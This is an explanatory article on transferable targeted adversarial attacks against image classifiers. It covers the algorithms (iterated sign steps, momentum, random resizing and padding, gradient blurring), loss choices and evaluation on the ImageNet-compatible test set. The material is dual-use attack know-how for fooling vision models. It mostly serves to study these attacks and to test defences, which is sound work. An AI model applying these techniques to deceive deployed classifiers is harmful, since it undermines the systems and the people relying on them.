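# Input diversification for transferable targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers

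## What is a targeted transfer attack on an image classifier?

A targeted transfer attack is a way of fooling an image classifier without having access to it. The attacker takes a photograph, changes its pixel values slightly, and aims for one particular wrong answer: a picture that still looks like a dog to any person, say, but that the classifier labels "airplane". The attacker builds the altered image on a different classifier, one whose inner workings are open to inspection, and hopes that the effect carries over. The classifier in the attacker's hands is the surrogate model, the unseen one is the victim model, the chosen wrong label is the target class, and the carrying-over is transfer. (Many papers write "source model" for the surrogate and "target model" for the victim.)

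Transfer is the hard part, because an image built this way tends to fit the surrogate too closely. Input diversification methods try to reduce this problem by having the attacker work on a randomly altered copy of the image at each step of the attack. The copy may be resized, cut into blocks, warped, or rendered on the surface of a 3D object. Nearly all of these methods modify one basic algorithm, which researchers put together between 2014 and 2017, and nearly all of the experiments use the same thousand test images.

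### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each between 0 and 255. A classifier is a function from that list to a label. Most of the classifiers in this literature learned their labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The last layer of such a network outputs 1,000 raw scores, one per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

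$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Suppose there were only three classes, with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%, so the classifier would predict the first class. Raising the second logit from 3 to 6, with the others fixed, would give the second class a probability of about 73%. The prediction would change as soon as that logit passed 5, so an attacker who wants the second label would need to change the pixels enough to raise its logit by just over 2.

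Small changes can supply them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are $n$ inputs, the average weight has size $m$, and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each one stays tiny. For the 268,203 numbers above, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with an average weight of size 0.001, changing each number by 0.01 (about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale) raises the score by 2.7. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.005, because increases and decreases in the score would mostly cancel.

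Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are linear enough for the argument to hold, and the results of a quick test were consistent with this. On images of handwritten digits, one step of this kind, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, made a simple classifier wrong 99.9% of the time and a deeper network 89.4% of the time.

An image altered on purpose in this way is an adversarial example, and the alteration is an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the most that any pixel value may change. The usual budget is 16 on the 0–255 scale, which papers write as 16/255. A value of 200 may end anywhere from 184 to 216, and a value of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255, the maximum. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels may change, and in practice nearly all of them do. The choice of 16 goes back at least to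 *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which went no higher because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's architecture and weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects each logit. In a query-based attack, the attacker can only send the victim an image, read the output, adjust the image and send it again. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, divides query-based attacks by whether the attacker reads numerical scores or only the predicted label. A transfer attack requires neither access to the victim's internals nor repeated queries. The attacker runs a white-box attack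 on the surrogate and submits the finished image to the victim without testing it there first.

Researchers who favour transfer attacks tend to present queries as unrealistic. Any public service that labels images gives its output to whoever asks, so *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (Byun, Cho and colleagues, 2022) seems to go too far in calling it unreasonable to assume that an attacker can see the victim's output. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) makes the better objection that using queries to train a copy of a victim takes an enormous number of them, along with the victim's full confidence scores.

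The attacker's goal matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, so with 1,000 classes, 999 labels count as success. Many of these mistakes are uninteresting, and Kurakin and colleagues noted in 2016 that such attacks often make a classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To get more interesting mistakes, they aimed their attack at the class that the classifier rated least likely for the image. A targeted attack like this succeeds only if the victim gives the specific wrong label that the attacker chose.

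Strong attacks are also useful to defenders. A service provider can run them against a model before release, and engineers can add adversarial images to the training data to produce an adversarially trained model. In the digit experiment, such training cut the deeper network's error on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest run by Google Brain in which the winning defence labelled 95% of adversarial images correctly on average over all the attacks, but only 12% against the attack it handled worst.

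### The standard algorithm

The attacker first needs a number that measures how far the surrogate is from giving the target class $t$. The traditional choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

$$J(x, t) = -\log p_t(x)$$

This loss is near zero when the surrogate is confident of the target class and large when the surrogate gives that class almost no probability. (Recent targeted attacks mostly replace it with the logit loss, which only pushes up the target class's logit.) The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would change if that value rose a little. An attacker who has the surrogate's weights can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass through the network.

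The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs of that list. In its targeted form it is a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full amount the cap allows, down if raising it would increase the loss and up if raising it would lower the loss. The formula ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries because the cap applies to each value separately. Moving one value less would not let another move further, so if the loss were linear, the best move would be the largest one for every value. An untargeted attack uses the same formula with a plus sign and the true label in place of $t$, to increase the loss on the true label.

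The trouble is that the loss is not linear over a distance of 16, and a direction that helps at the start may be wrong halfway there. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time. This is the iterated sign attack, which most papers call I-FGSM:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i, t))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

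The step size is $\alpha$. After each step, clipping enforces the budget by moving any pixel value that differs from the original photograph by more than $\epsilon$ back to the nearest edge of the permitted range. It also sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255.

The 2016 version moved each pixel value by 1 per step and, for a budget of 16, ran for 20 steps. Targeted attacks now typically use a step of 2/255 and 300 iterations, following *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), which found that targeted attacks keep improving long after the about 20 iterations allowed in earlier papers, and that the step size makes little difference. At this step size, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit of the 16/255 budget after eight steps. The remaining 292 iterations adjust the perturbation within the budget, moving some pixel values from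 one side of the allowed range to the other as the gradient changes.

Taking more steps can make an attack transfer less well. In untargeted tests, Dong and colleagues built images on a surrogate, Inception-v3, and tried them on both that network and a victim, its successor Inception-v4. A single-step attack fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the victim 28.2%. The iterated attack fooled the surrogate every time but the victim only 22.8% of the time. In their account, the single step underfits because it relies on a straight-line approximation that fails at that distance. The iterated attack overfits because it follows the surrogate's gradient greedily into some local quirk that the victim doesn't share.

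Their remedy was momentum. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and steps according to the sign of the total:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu \, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_i, t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_i, t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\big\}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Dividing by it gives each iteration equal weight, even though gradients vary a good deal in size between iterations. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how long old gradients count. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to the plain iterated attack, and at $\mu = 1$, the value Dong's team used in the 2017 contest, old gradients never fade. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign no longer bounces back and forth, because the total changes sign only when new gradients outweigh the accumulated ones. In the Inception test, momentum kept the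 success rate on the surrogate at 100% and raised the rate on the victim from 22.8% to 48.8%. Later papers abbreviate the method to MI.

Input diversification changes one term in this loop. The attacker computes the gradient of $J(T(x_i), t)$ instead of $J(x_i, t)$, where $T$ is a random transformation, such as a resize, that is redrawn over the iterations. The sign, clipping and momentum stay the same. The final adversarial example is still a 2D image within the perturbation budget, and the victim model receives it untransformed.

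### The test images and the success rate

The usual test set comes from a contest that Google Brain ran as part of the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers wanted entrants to be able to reuse existing classifiers, but on images that nobody had trained or tuned on. They gathered photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a classifier trained on ImageNet, and checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 of these images for development, and the organisers held back another 5,000 for the final scoring. Researchers now call the 1,000 development images the ImageNet-compatible dataset. Each image is 299 by 299 pixels and has a true label and an assigned target class.

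The contest also gave an early measure of how hard the targeted task is. The best untargeted attack scored 0.78, meaning that it fooled the defences on 78% of attempts. The best of 65 targeted entries scored 0.40, about twice the 0.20 of the organisers' iterated baseline. Dong's team won both tracks, but reported seeing no transfer at all in targeted attacks, so its targeted entry aimed directly at several publicly available models. Much of the 0.40 may therefore reflect defences built on those same models, so the score is not a reliable measure of the transfer rate.

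*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, rejects the dataset because some of the photographs have watermarks or already look edited, and because uniform image sizes are unrealistic. It also says that the victim model should classify the clean images easily, since otherwise some attacks count as successes only because the model was already wrong. This matters less for targeted attacks, because the victim's wrong label for a clean image will seldom be the assigned target class. Another concern is that the organisers wanted fresh images, but researchers have been developing attacks on the same thousand since 2017.

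The targeted success rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim labels as the target class:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[f(x_k^{adv}) = t_k\big]$$

Here $f$ is the victim, and $N$, the number of images, is normally 1,000. The bracket is 1 if the victim assigns the image to the target class and 0 otherwise, even if the victim misclassifies the image as something else. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a "fooling rate" that excludes images that failed on the surrogate. If 900 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate and 470 of those also fool the victim, the success rate is 47.0% and the fooling rate is 52.2%. The two rates are nearly equal when the attack almost always works on the surrogate, as it usually does after 300 iterations.

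A success rate from 1,000 images carries sampling error. Byun and colleagues report one case with exactly the numbers above: images built on the network VGG-16 hit the target class on MobileNet-v2 47.0% of the time, or 470 in 1,000. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Another thousand photographs of the same kind could easily have given 45% or 49%, and a 95% interval runs from about 44% to 50%. For two attacks tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, so a lead of a point or two would mean little.

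In practice both attacks run on the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise because photographs on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference. The standard error then depends on how many images only one attack succeeds on. With 200 such images, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, and with 60 it is about 0.8. The results tables of Zhao and colleagues and of Byun and colleagues list only the success rates, so readers can't calculate this error. Averaging over many surrogate–victim pairs reduces the error less than one might hope, because every pair is tested on the same thousand photographs.

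## Why do targeted attacks so often fail on models they were not built on?

An untargeted attack can leave the true class's region in almost any direction, but a targeted attack has to reach the target class's region, and the attacker knows where that region lies only for the surrogate model. Targeted attacks therefore rarely transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how often an attack on each image would transfer to other models. The average for targeted attacks was 0.02, and no image scored above 0.6.

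Some target classes are much easier to reach than others. Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by predicted likelihood for the clean photograph, then targeted classes of different ranks. With the logit loss, the attack succeeded 83.8% of the time for the second-ranked class, 71.0% for the 500th and 52.8% for the 1000th. With cross-entropy, the success rate fell from 89.9% for the second-ranked class to 25.1% for the 1000th. Targeting the second-ranked class is nearly the same as an untargeted attack, because that class is usually the easiest wrong answer to reach.

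### Fitting the surrogate too closely

The overfitting that Dong and colleagues described in untargeted attacks is a bigger problem in targeted ones, which follow the surrogate's gradient for hundreds of steps and so have more chances to pick up patterns that other models don't respond to. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy and the logit loss both achieved near-perfect results on the surrogate, but their results on victim models were very different.

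The perturbation budget can't be the only reason targeted attacks fail to transfer, though a change of 16 per pixel value may be too small to draw an airplane. Zhao and colleagues also ran a version with no budget, starting from random noise. Images built on ResNet-50 with cross-entropy then hit the target class only 69.3% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 54.1% on VGG-16. The unbounded images also showed recognisable features of the target class. Zhao's team concluded that targeted transfer depends on features that many models learn and people can recognise, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to a person.

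The same team compared three standard aids to transfer, one at a time. Momentum barely helped, and the same was true of translation invariance (TI), which smooths the gradient to imitate averaging over shifted copies of the image. Diverse inputs (DI), which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, produced substantial targeted transfer. The overfitting account would predict this, because a pattern that works at only one size and position fails when the image is resized and padded. However, the experiment measured success rates and did not measure overfitting directly.

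Success also depends on the choice of surrogate. With the logit loss, images built on ResNet-50 hit the target on VGG-16 62.7% of the time, while images built on VGG-16 hit it on ResNet-50 only 11.2% of the time. Zhao's team suggests that ResNet-50 makes a better surrogate because of its skip connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. Dissimilarity between the two networks can't explain the gap, because it is the same in both directions.

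Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* that targeted attacks also fail because an attacker who works from one photograph and one classifier never sees the range of pictures that make up the target class. They therefore train a separate network on such pictures, which takes far more computation than changing the attack's loss or its inputs.

### Where each model looks

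In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks often fail on other models because models detect the target class in very different parts of an image. Citing earlier research, they say that different models tend to recognise the true class from overlapping parts. In one of their examples, an attack on VGG-16 produced a "marmoset" in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 relied on the lower right of the image to detect that class.

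To measure this, they used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a class's score. They kept the hottest part of each map and calculated how much of the victim's hot region lay inside the surrogate's. Across 200 images built on VGG-16 with cross-entropy, the average overlap was 38% for both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and 25% for Inception-v3.

These numbers show a mismatch, but they are weak evidence that the mismatch causes the failures. There is no matching figure for the true class, so the claim that target regions differ more than true-class regions depends on comparing two separate studies. The attack also succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on the three victim models, so nearly all of the maps come from failed attacks. If a model detects no marmoset in an image, its marmoset map has no particular region to highlight, so the mismatch could be a result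 of the failure. Zeng's team found that building the target class into many parts of the image raised both the overlap and the success rate, which would be expected whether the mismatch causes the failures or results from them.

### The shrinking gradient

Another explanation concerns the loss function. Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

$$J = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

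and its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_t - 1$$

The derivative is negative because raising the target's logit lowers the loss. When the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 1%, the derivative is −0.99. At 50% it is −0.5, and at 99% it is −0.01, about a hundredth of its original size. With only two classes, a lead of 4.6 logits is enough to reach 99%. The logit loss, $L = -z_t$, has a derivative of −1 at every level of confidence, so the gradient stays full-sized long after the surrogate assigns the target a high probability. This matters because the victim may not yet classify the image as the target.

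Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, built a new loss around this problem. They borrowed a distance from the Poincaré ball, a geometry inside a ball of radius 1 in which distances grow without limit towards the surface:

$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits, divided by the sum of their absolute values so that it fits inside the ball. The point $v$ represents the target class as a list with 1 in the target's position and 0 elsewhere, moved very slightly inward from the surface to keep the distance finite. As the attack gets closer to its goal, $u$ approaches the surface near $v$, so the denominator shrinks and the gradient grows.

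Li's team also noticed that victims often gave their adversarial images the true label. Cross-entropy has no special term for the true class, so they added a triplet loss:

$$L_{trip} = \big[D(l, y_{target}) - D(l, y_{true}) + \gamma\big]_+$$

$D$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the logits $l$ and the vector that represents a class. The penalty is zero once $D$ is smaller for the target class than for the true class by a margin $\gamma$, set to 0.007.

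They tested this on six ordinary networks, attacking five at once for 20 iterations and testing the resulting images on the sixth. Cross-entropy with DI had an average targeted success rate of 29.1%. The Poincaré distance raised this to 35.9%, and adding the triplet term raised it to 38.0%, so most of the gain came from the distance.

### Twenty iterations or three hundred

Researchers had carried the usual limit of 20 iterations over from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. To see how the limit affected comparisons between losses, Zhao and colleagues took four networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3), used each as the surrogate against the other three, and compared cross-entropy, Li's combined loss and the logit loss. Every attack used momentum, TI and DI, so only the loss differed. These are the targeted success rates for two of the twelve pairs:

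| Surrogate → victim | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| | Poincaré + triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 13.1% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| | Poincaré + triplet | 10.1% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| | Logit | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% |

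In the first pair, the three losses are within 3 points of each other at 20 iterations but 30 points apart at 300 iterations. A researcher who stopped at 20 would have concluded that the choice of loss hardly matters.

Stopping early can also rank the methods in the wrong order. When the team attacked several surrogates at once and tested on victims similar in design to some of them, Li's loss averaged 56.8% success after 20 iterations, against 51.6% for cross-entropy. After 100 iterations, cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4%. The 20-iteration result reflected how quickly each attack improved rather than how well it eventually performed. The short limit is also unrealistic, since an attacker could run 300 iterations in about three seconds per image on a single graphics card.

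That ensemble test was easy enough that all three losses scored between 84% and 89%. In a harder version, where no surrogate shared the victim's type of architecture, the logit loss clearly did best and Li's loss sometimes came last.

### What harm can a small gradient do if only signs count?

There is a gap in the shrinking-gradient argument. The standard attack uses only the gradient's signs. To see what this leaves, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image:

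$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{k\neq t} q_k \nabla_x z_k\Big], \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_t}$$

The gradient shrinks only through the factor $(1-p_t)$, and taking the gradient's sign removes that factor. The version of momentum that divides each gradient by its total size also removes it. An attack therefore changes the pixels by as much per step at 99% confidence as at 1%.

Zhao and colleagues blame the vanishing gradient. They also argue that Li's loss did badly because its growing gradients make the steps too large, so that the attack overshoots. Neither explanation addresses the fact that a sign step has the same length however large the gradient is. In their own tests, step length hardly mattered.

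Li and colleagues say that even with the division, the steps near the end of an attack become too alike, because momentum gives every old gradient the same weight whether or not it was informative. They call this "noise curing". On the first ten images of the test set, successive perturbations became very similar in the last few of 20 iterations, though less so with the Poincaré distance. But old gradients accumulate under any loss, so this alone doesn't explain why cross-entropy should suffer most.

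The algorithm Li's team printed for its own attack leaves out the division, which makes the size of the gradient matter a great deal. Suppose ten early gradients each push a pixel value in one direction with strength 0.5, for a total of 5. Later gradients of strength 0.01 would need 500 iterations to cancel that total, so the direction is effectively fixed. A loss whose gradients grow would avoid this, so the Poincaré distance may have helped by giving recent gradients more weight in the momentum.

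Cross-entropy may also hurt transfer by concentrating on a few non-target classes. It raises the target's logit and pushes down the others in proportion to their probabilities. A class whose logit is three higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight, so most of the downward push can fall on one or two classes that happen to rank high on this surrogate. The logit loss has no term for the non-target classes.

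An older loss, by Carlini and Wagner, helps separate the effect of the gradient's size from that of its direction. It widens the gap between the target's logit and the highest rival's, and without a cap, its gradient doesn't shrink as confidence rises. Zhao and colleagues found that it still transferred worse than the logit loss, by about 20% on average with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so keeping the gradient from shrinking is evidently not enough. They suspect that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit.

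Direction does not easily explain the timing, though. Cross-entropy weights the rival classes by the same rule at iteration 10 as at iteration 200, yet on ResNet-50 it does almost as well as the logit loss for the first 20 iterations and falls behind only later. Frozen momentum fits that pattern better. Running cross-entropy with and without the division, and changing nothing else, would do much to settle which explanation is right.

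### Widening the margin

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked how far the target's logit exceeded those of competing classes as they built 50 adversarial images on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, this margin rose sharply in the first few iterations and then levelled off at around 10, after which the logits of the target and competing classes fell together. Under the logit loss, the margin kept growing. Numerical rounding is unlikely to have caused the plateau, since 32-bit arithmetic would not round $1-p_t$ to zero until the margin reached about 17.

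Their simplest remedy is to divide every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. With $T=5$, a lead of 10 becomes a lead of 2. In the two-class case, the target's probability is then 88% instead of 99.995%, so widening the margin can still reduce the loss appreciably. For attacks built on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, success after 300 iterations rose from 19.5% at $T=0.5$ to 42.7% at $T=1$ (plain cross-entropy), 67.7% at $T=2$ and 77.8% at $T=5$. It fell to 72.3% at $T=100$, close to the 71.8% they got with the logit loss.

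The result at $T=100$ shows that a gradient that is small throughout does no harm. The gradient there is only about a hundredth the size of the logit loss's, but Weng's team points out that the sign step ignores this difference and that the two losses push in nearly the same direction. The rest of the sweep is harder to interpret, because a higher temperature both slows the gradient's shrinking and spreads the downward push over more rivals. At $T=5$, a rival three logits ahead of another gets less than twice its weight, compared with about 20 times at $T=1$.

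The team also tried two losses without a temperature to choose:

- The margin loss divides the logits by the current gap between the top two. Once the target leads, its lead over the nearest rival always counts as 1, and its probability can never pass 73%.
- The angle loss turns the network's final features towards the weights that define the target class, ignoring the length of both.

Neither the margin loss nor the angle loss is best in every setting. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the margin loss reached 14.5%, the logit loss 13.9%, cross-entropy at $T=5$ 7.8% and the angle loss 0.5%. But when Weng and colleagues targeted the least likely class, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the angle loss reached 66.3%, the logit loss 52.4% and the margin loss 23.0%. Plain cross-entropy reached 7.0% in that test, but Zhao's team had reported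 25.1%, so it is uncertain how much worse cross-entropy does on hard targets.

The gains over the logit loss are much smaller than the logit loss's gain over cross-entropy, and in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the logit and logit-margin attacks perform almost equally well. A follow-up by Weng's group, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), acknowledges that an attacker with a new surrogate would first have to find out which correction suits it, and proposes a normalised version to avoid the search.

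Researchers still disagree about whether attacks should lower the scores of non-target classes. Zhao's team considered it unnecessary, while Weng's best results on ResNet-50 came from losses that partly do this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition*, also steer images away from non-target classes and report better transfer than similar earlier attacks, but their method makes several other changes too.

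## How do random resizing, shifting and brightness scaling help?

Random resizing, shifting and brightness scaling make it harder for an attack to rely on quirks of the surrogate, such as patterns that work at only one size or position. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, random resizing raised the targeted success rate from 3.2% to 62.2%.

### Minimising an average loss

The ordinary attacker looks for an image with a low loss on the surrogate. With input diversification, the attacker looks for an image whose loss is low on average over many random transformations:

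$$\min_{x^{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J(T(x^{adv}),t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^{adv}-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of possible transformations with their probabilities, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that range, and the constraint is the usual perturbation budget. Running the network on every possible size and position would take far too long, so the attacker estimates the gradient of the average from $m$ random draws:

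$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x J(T_k(x_i),t)$$

Often $m$ is just 1, with a new draw at each step.

The attacker needs a gradient for the original pixels, but the network only sees the transformed ones, so the gradient has to pass back through the transformation. Suppose that resizing makes a new pixel out of 70% of one original pixel and 30% of its neighbour. The gradient for the new pixel then flows back to those two in the same proportions. Resizing, padding, shifting and brightness scaling are all linear operations of the form $T(x)=Mx+b$, for which the rule is

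$$\nabla_x J(T(x),t) = M^{\top}\,\nabla_u J(u,t), \qquad u=T(x)$$

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this objective, called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They wanted to address the tendency of adversarial images to stop working when photographed from a new angle or in different light. They built targeted adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs under random rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise, and the classifier gave the target class for 96.4% of the transformed views on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

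All of these tests were white-box, so they don't directly measure transfer. However, a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation, which matters for transfer attacks because their perturbations have a fixed limit of 16.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used random transformations to reduce overfitting to the surrogate, drawing one per step without averaging over several. A single draw gives a crude estimate of the average gradient, and a sign attack that relies on it can move a pixel the wrong way more often than not. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 under 30% of the transformations and −1 under the other 70%. The average is +0.2, so a targeted attack should lower the pixel value, but a plain sign attack with one draw per step would raise it 70% of the time. Momentum largely fixes this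 because it adds up the gradients before taking the sign, so the large positive ones outweigh the more frequent small negative ones.

That may be part of why momentum and random resizing work well together. In untargeted tests by Xie and colleagues, images made using ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 20.8% of the time with the plain iterated attack, 50.1% with momentum, 53.8% with random resizing and 78.9% with both.

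### Does a transformed input act like a new surrogate?

Attacking several surrogates at once improves transfer, but the attacker needs several good surrogates. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) argued that transformations can supply extra surrogates without training more networks. They compared an attack to training a network. Training adjusts the weights to fit the training data, in the hope that the network does well on new data. In an attack, the image corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the victim to the new data. More training data reduces overfitting, so using more surrogates should also reduce it.

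Their definition of a loss-preserving transformation is one for which

$$J(T(x),y)\approx J(x,y)$$

for any image $x$ with true label $y$. Given such a transformation, $f'(x)=f(T(x))$ is a classifier that does about as well as $f$, and Lin and colleagues count it as a new model. They call the trick model augmentation.

Preserving the loss can't fully explain why these transformations help. If $x$ and $T(x)$ had exactly the same loss for every image, $J(T(x),y)$ and $J(x,y)$ would be the same function with the same gradient, and averaging over transformations would change nothing. The transformation has to change the gradient while leaving the photograph recognisable, as small resizes plausibly do. Xie's team started from earlier findings that simple transformations often stop adversarial images from fooling a classifier, while leaving the photograph recognisable to it. An attacker who trains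 against those transformations has to find a perturbation that still works after they are applied.

Untargeted tests by Xie and colleagues suggest that the new models are reasonable substitutes for different networks, even though they share every weight with the old one. Images built on a single ordinary network with random resizing, and no momentum, fooled Inception-v3 between 43.3% and 53.8% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Images built on six other networks at once, without resizing, fooled it 43.7% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the six, since three of them were adversarially trained and so were harder to attack in the same small number of steps. Resizing also helped when the attacker had all six, raising the rate to 69.9%.

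### Random resizing and padding

The method that Xie's team introduced, diverse inputs or DI, works on a 299-pixel-wide image as follows:

1. With probability $p$, transform the image at this step. Otherwise use it as it is.
2. Pick a random width from 299 up to 330 pixels and enlarge the image to that size.
3. Place it at a random position in a 330 by 330 frame and fill the rest with zeros, which are black.
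4. Run the surrogate on the result and pass the gradient back to the original pixels.

DI shifts the photograph as well as resizing it, because the spare pixels can be divided between opposite sides in different ways. If the random width is 310, there are 20 spare pixels both horizontally and vertically. If it is 299, there are 31, which allows 1,024 possible positions.

Xie and colleagues set $p$, the probability of transforming the image, to 0.5 in most of their tests. A higher $p$ improved transfer but reduced success on the surrogates, because the attack used the untransformed image less often. They recommended $p=1$ against a completely unfamiliar victim model. They also tried rotation and flipping, and found that resizing with padding transferred best.

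Random resizing and padding began as a defence. The runner-up in the defence track of the 2017 contest applied it to every incoming image to try to break the perturbation, and the attack applies the same operation while generating it. Adding DI to momentum raised untargeted success from 45.7% to 69.8% against that defence, but only from 14.9% to 20.0% against the winning entry, which removed noise from the image instead. A good part of the larger gain may come from optimising against the defence's own transformation, but not all of it can, since DI also helps against ordinary classifiers that don't transform their inputs.

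Xie's team hypothesized that resizing helps transfer because networks trained on the same photographs have similarly structured decision boundaries, so an image that stays adversarial throughout a small region on one network is more likely to be adversarial on another. They left this hypothesis to be tested later. Even if it is right, it may not hold for every surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing harms transfer when the surrogate is itself a robust model.

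### Shifting the image by blurring the gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) designed the attack in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* to fool defended models, which tend to base their predictions on different parts of an image than ordinary models do. A perturbation tied to the regions that matter to the surrogate would therefore fail against them. To avoid this, the attack minimises a weighted average of the loss over shifted copies of the image, with smaller weights for larger shifts.

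Doing this directly is expensive. With shifts of up to $k$ pixels in each direction there are $(2k+1)^2$ copies, which makes 225 for $k=7$. The translation-invariant method, TI, replaces them with a single gradient. It assumes that the gradient at a shifted image is nearly the same as the gradient at the original. The attacker can then compute the gradient once, shift copies of it, and average them:

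$$\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,T_{-a,-b}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big) \;=\; W * \nabla_x J(x,t)$$

$T_{-a,-b}$ undoes a shift of $a$ pixels along one axis and $b$ along the other. The asterisk stands for convolution, which here blurs the gradient by replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The kernel $W$ is the table of weights.

Take a row of five pixels with the gradient

$$(4,\; -2,\; 6,\; 1,\; -3)$$

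and the kernel $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$, treating anything beyond the ends as zero. The new second number is $\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac12\cdot(-2)+\tfrac14\cdot 6 = 1.5$. Doing the same for the others gives

$$(1.5,\; 1.5,\; 2.75,\; 1.25,\; -1.25)$$

The step uses only the signs, which were $(+,-,+,+,-)$ and are now $(+,+,+,+,-)$. The second pixel value would have gone up while its neighbours went down, but after blurring it goes down with them. Blurring over a whole image produces smoother perturbations with less pixel-by-pixel detail.

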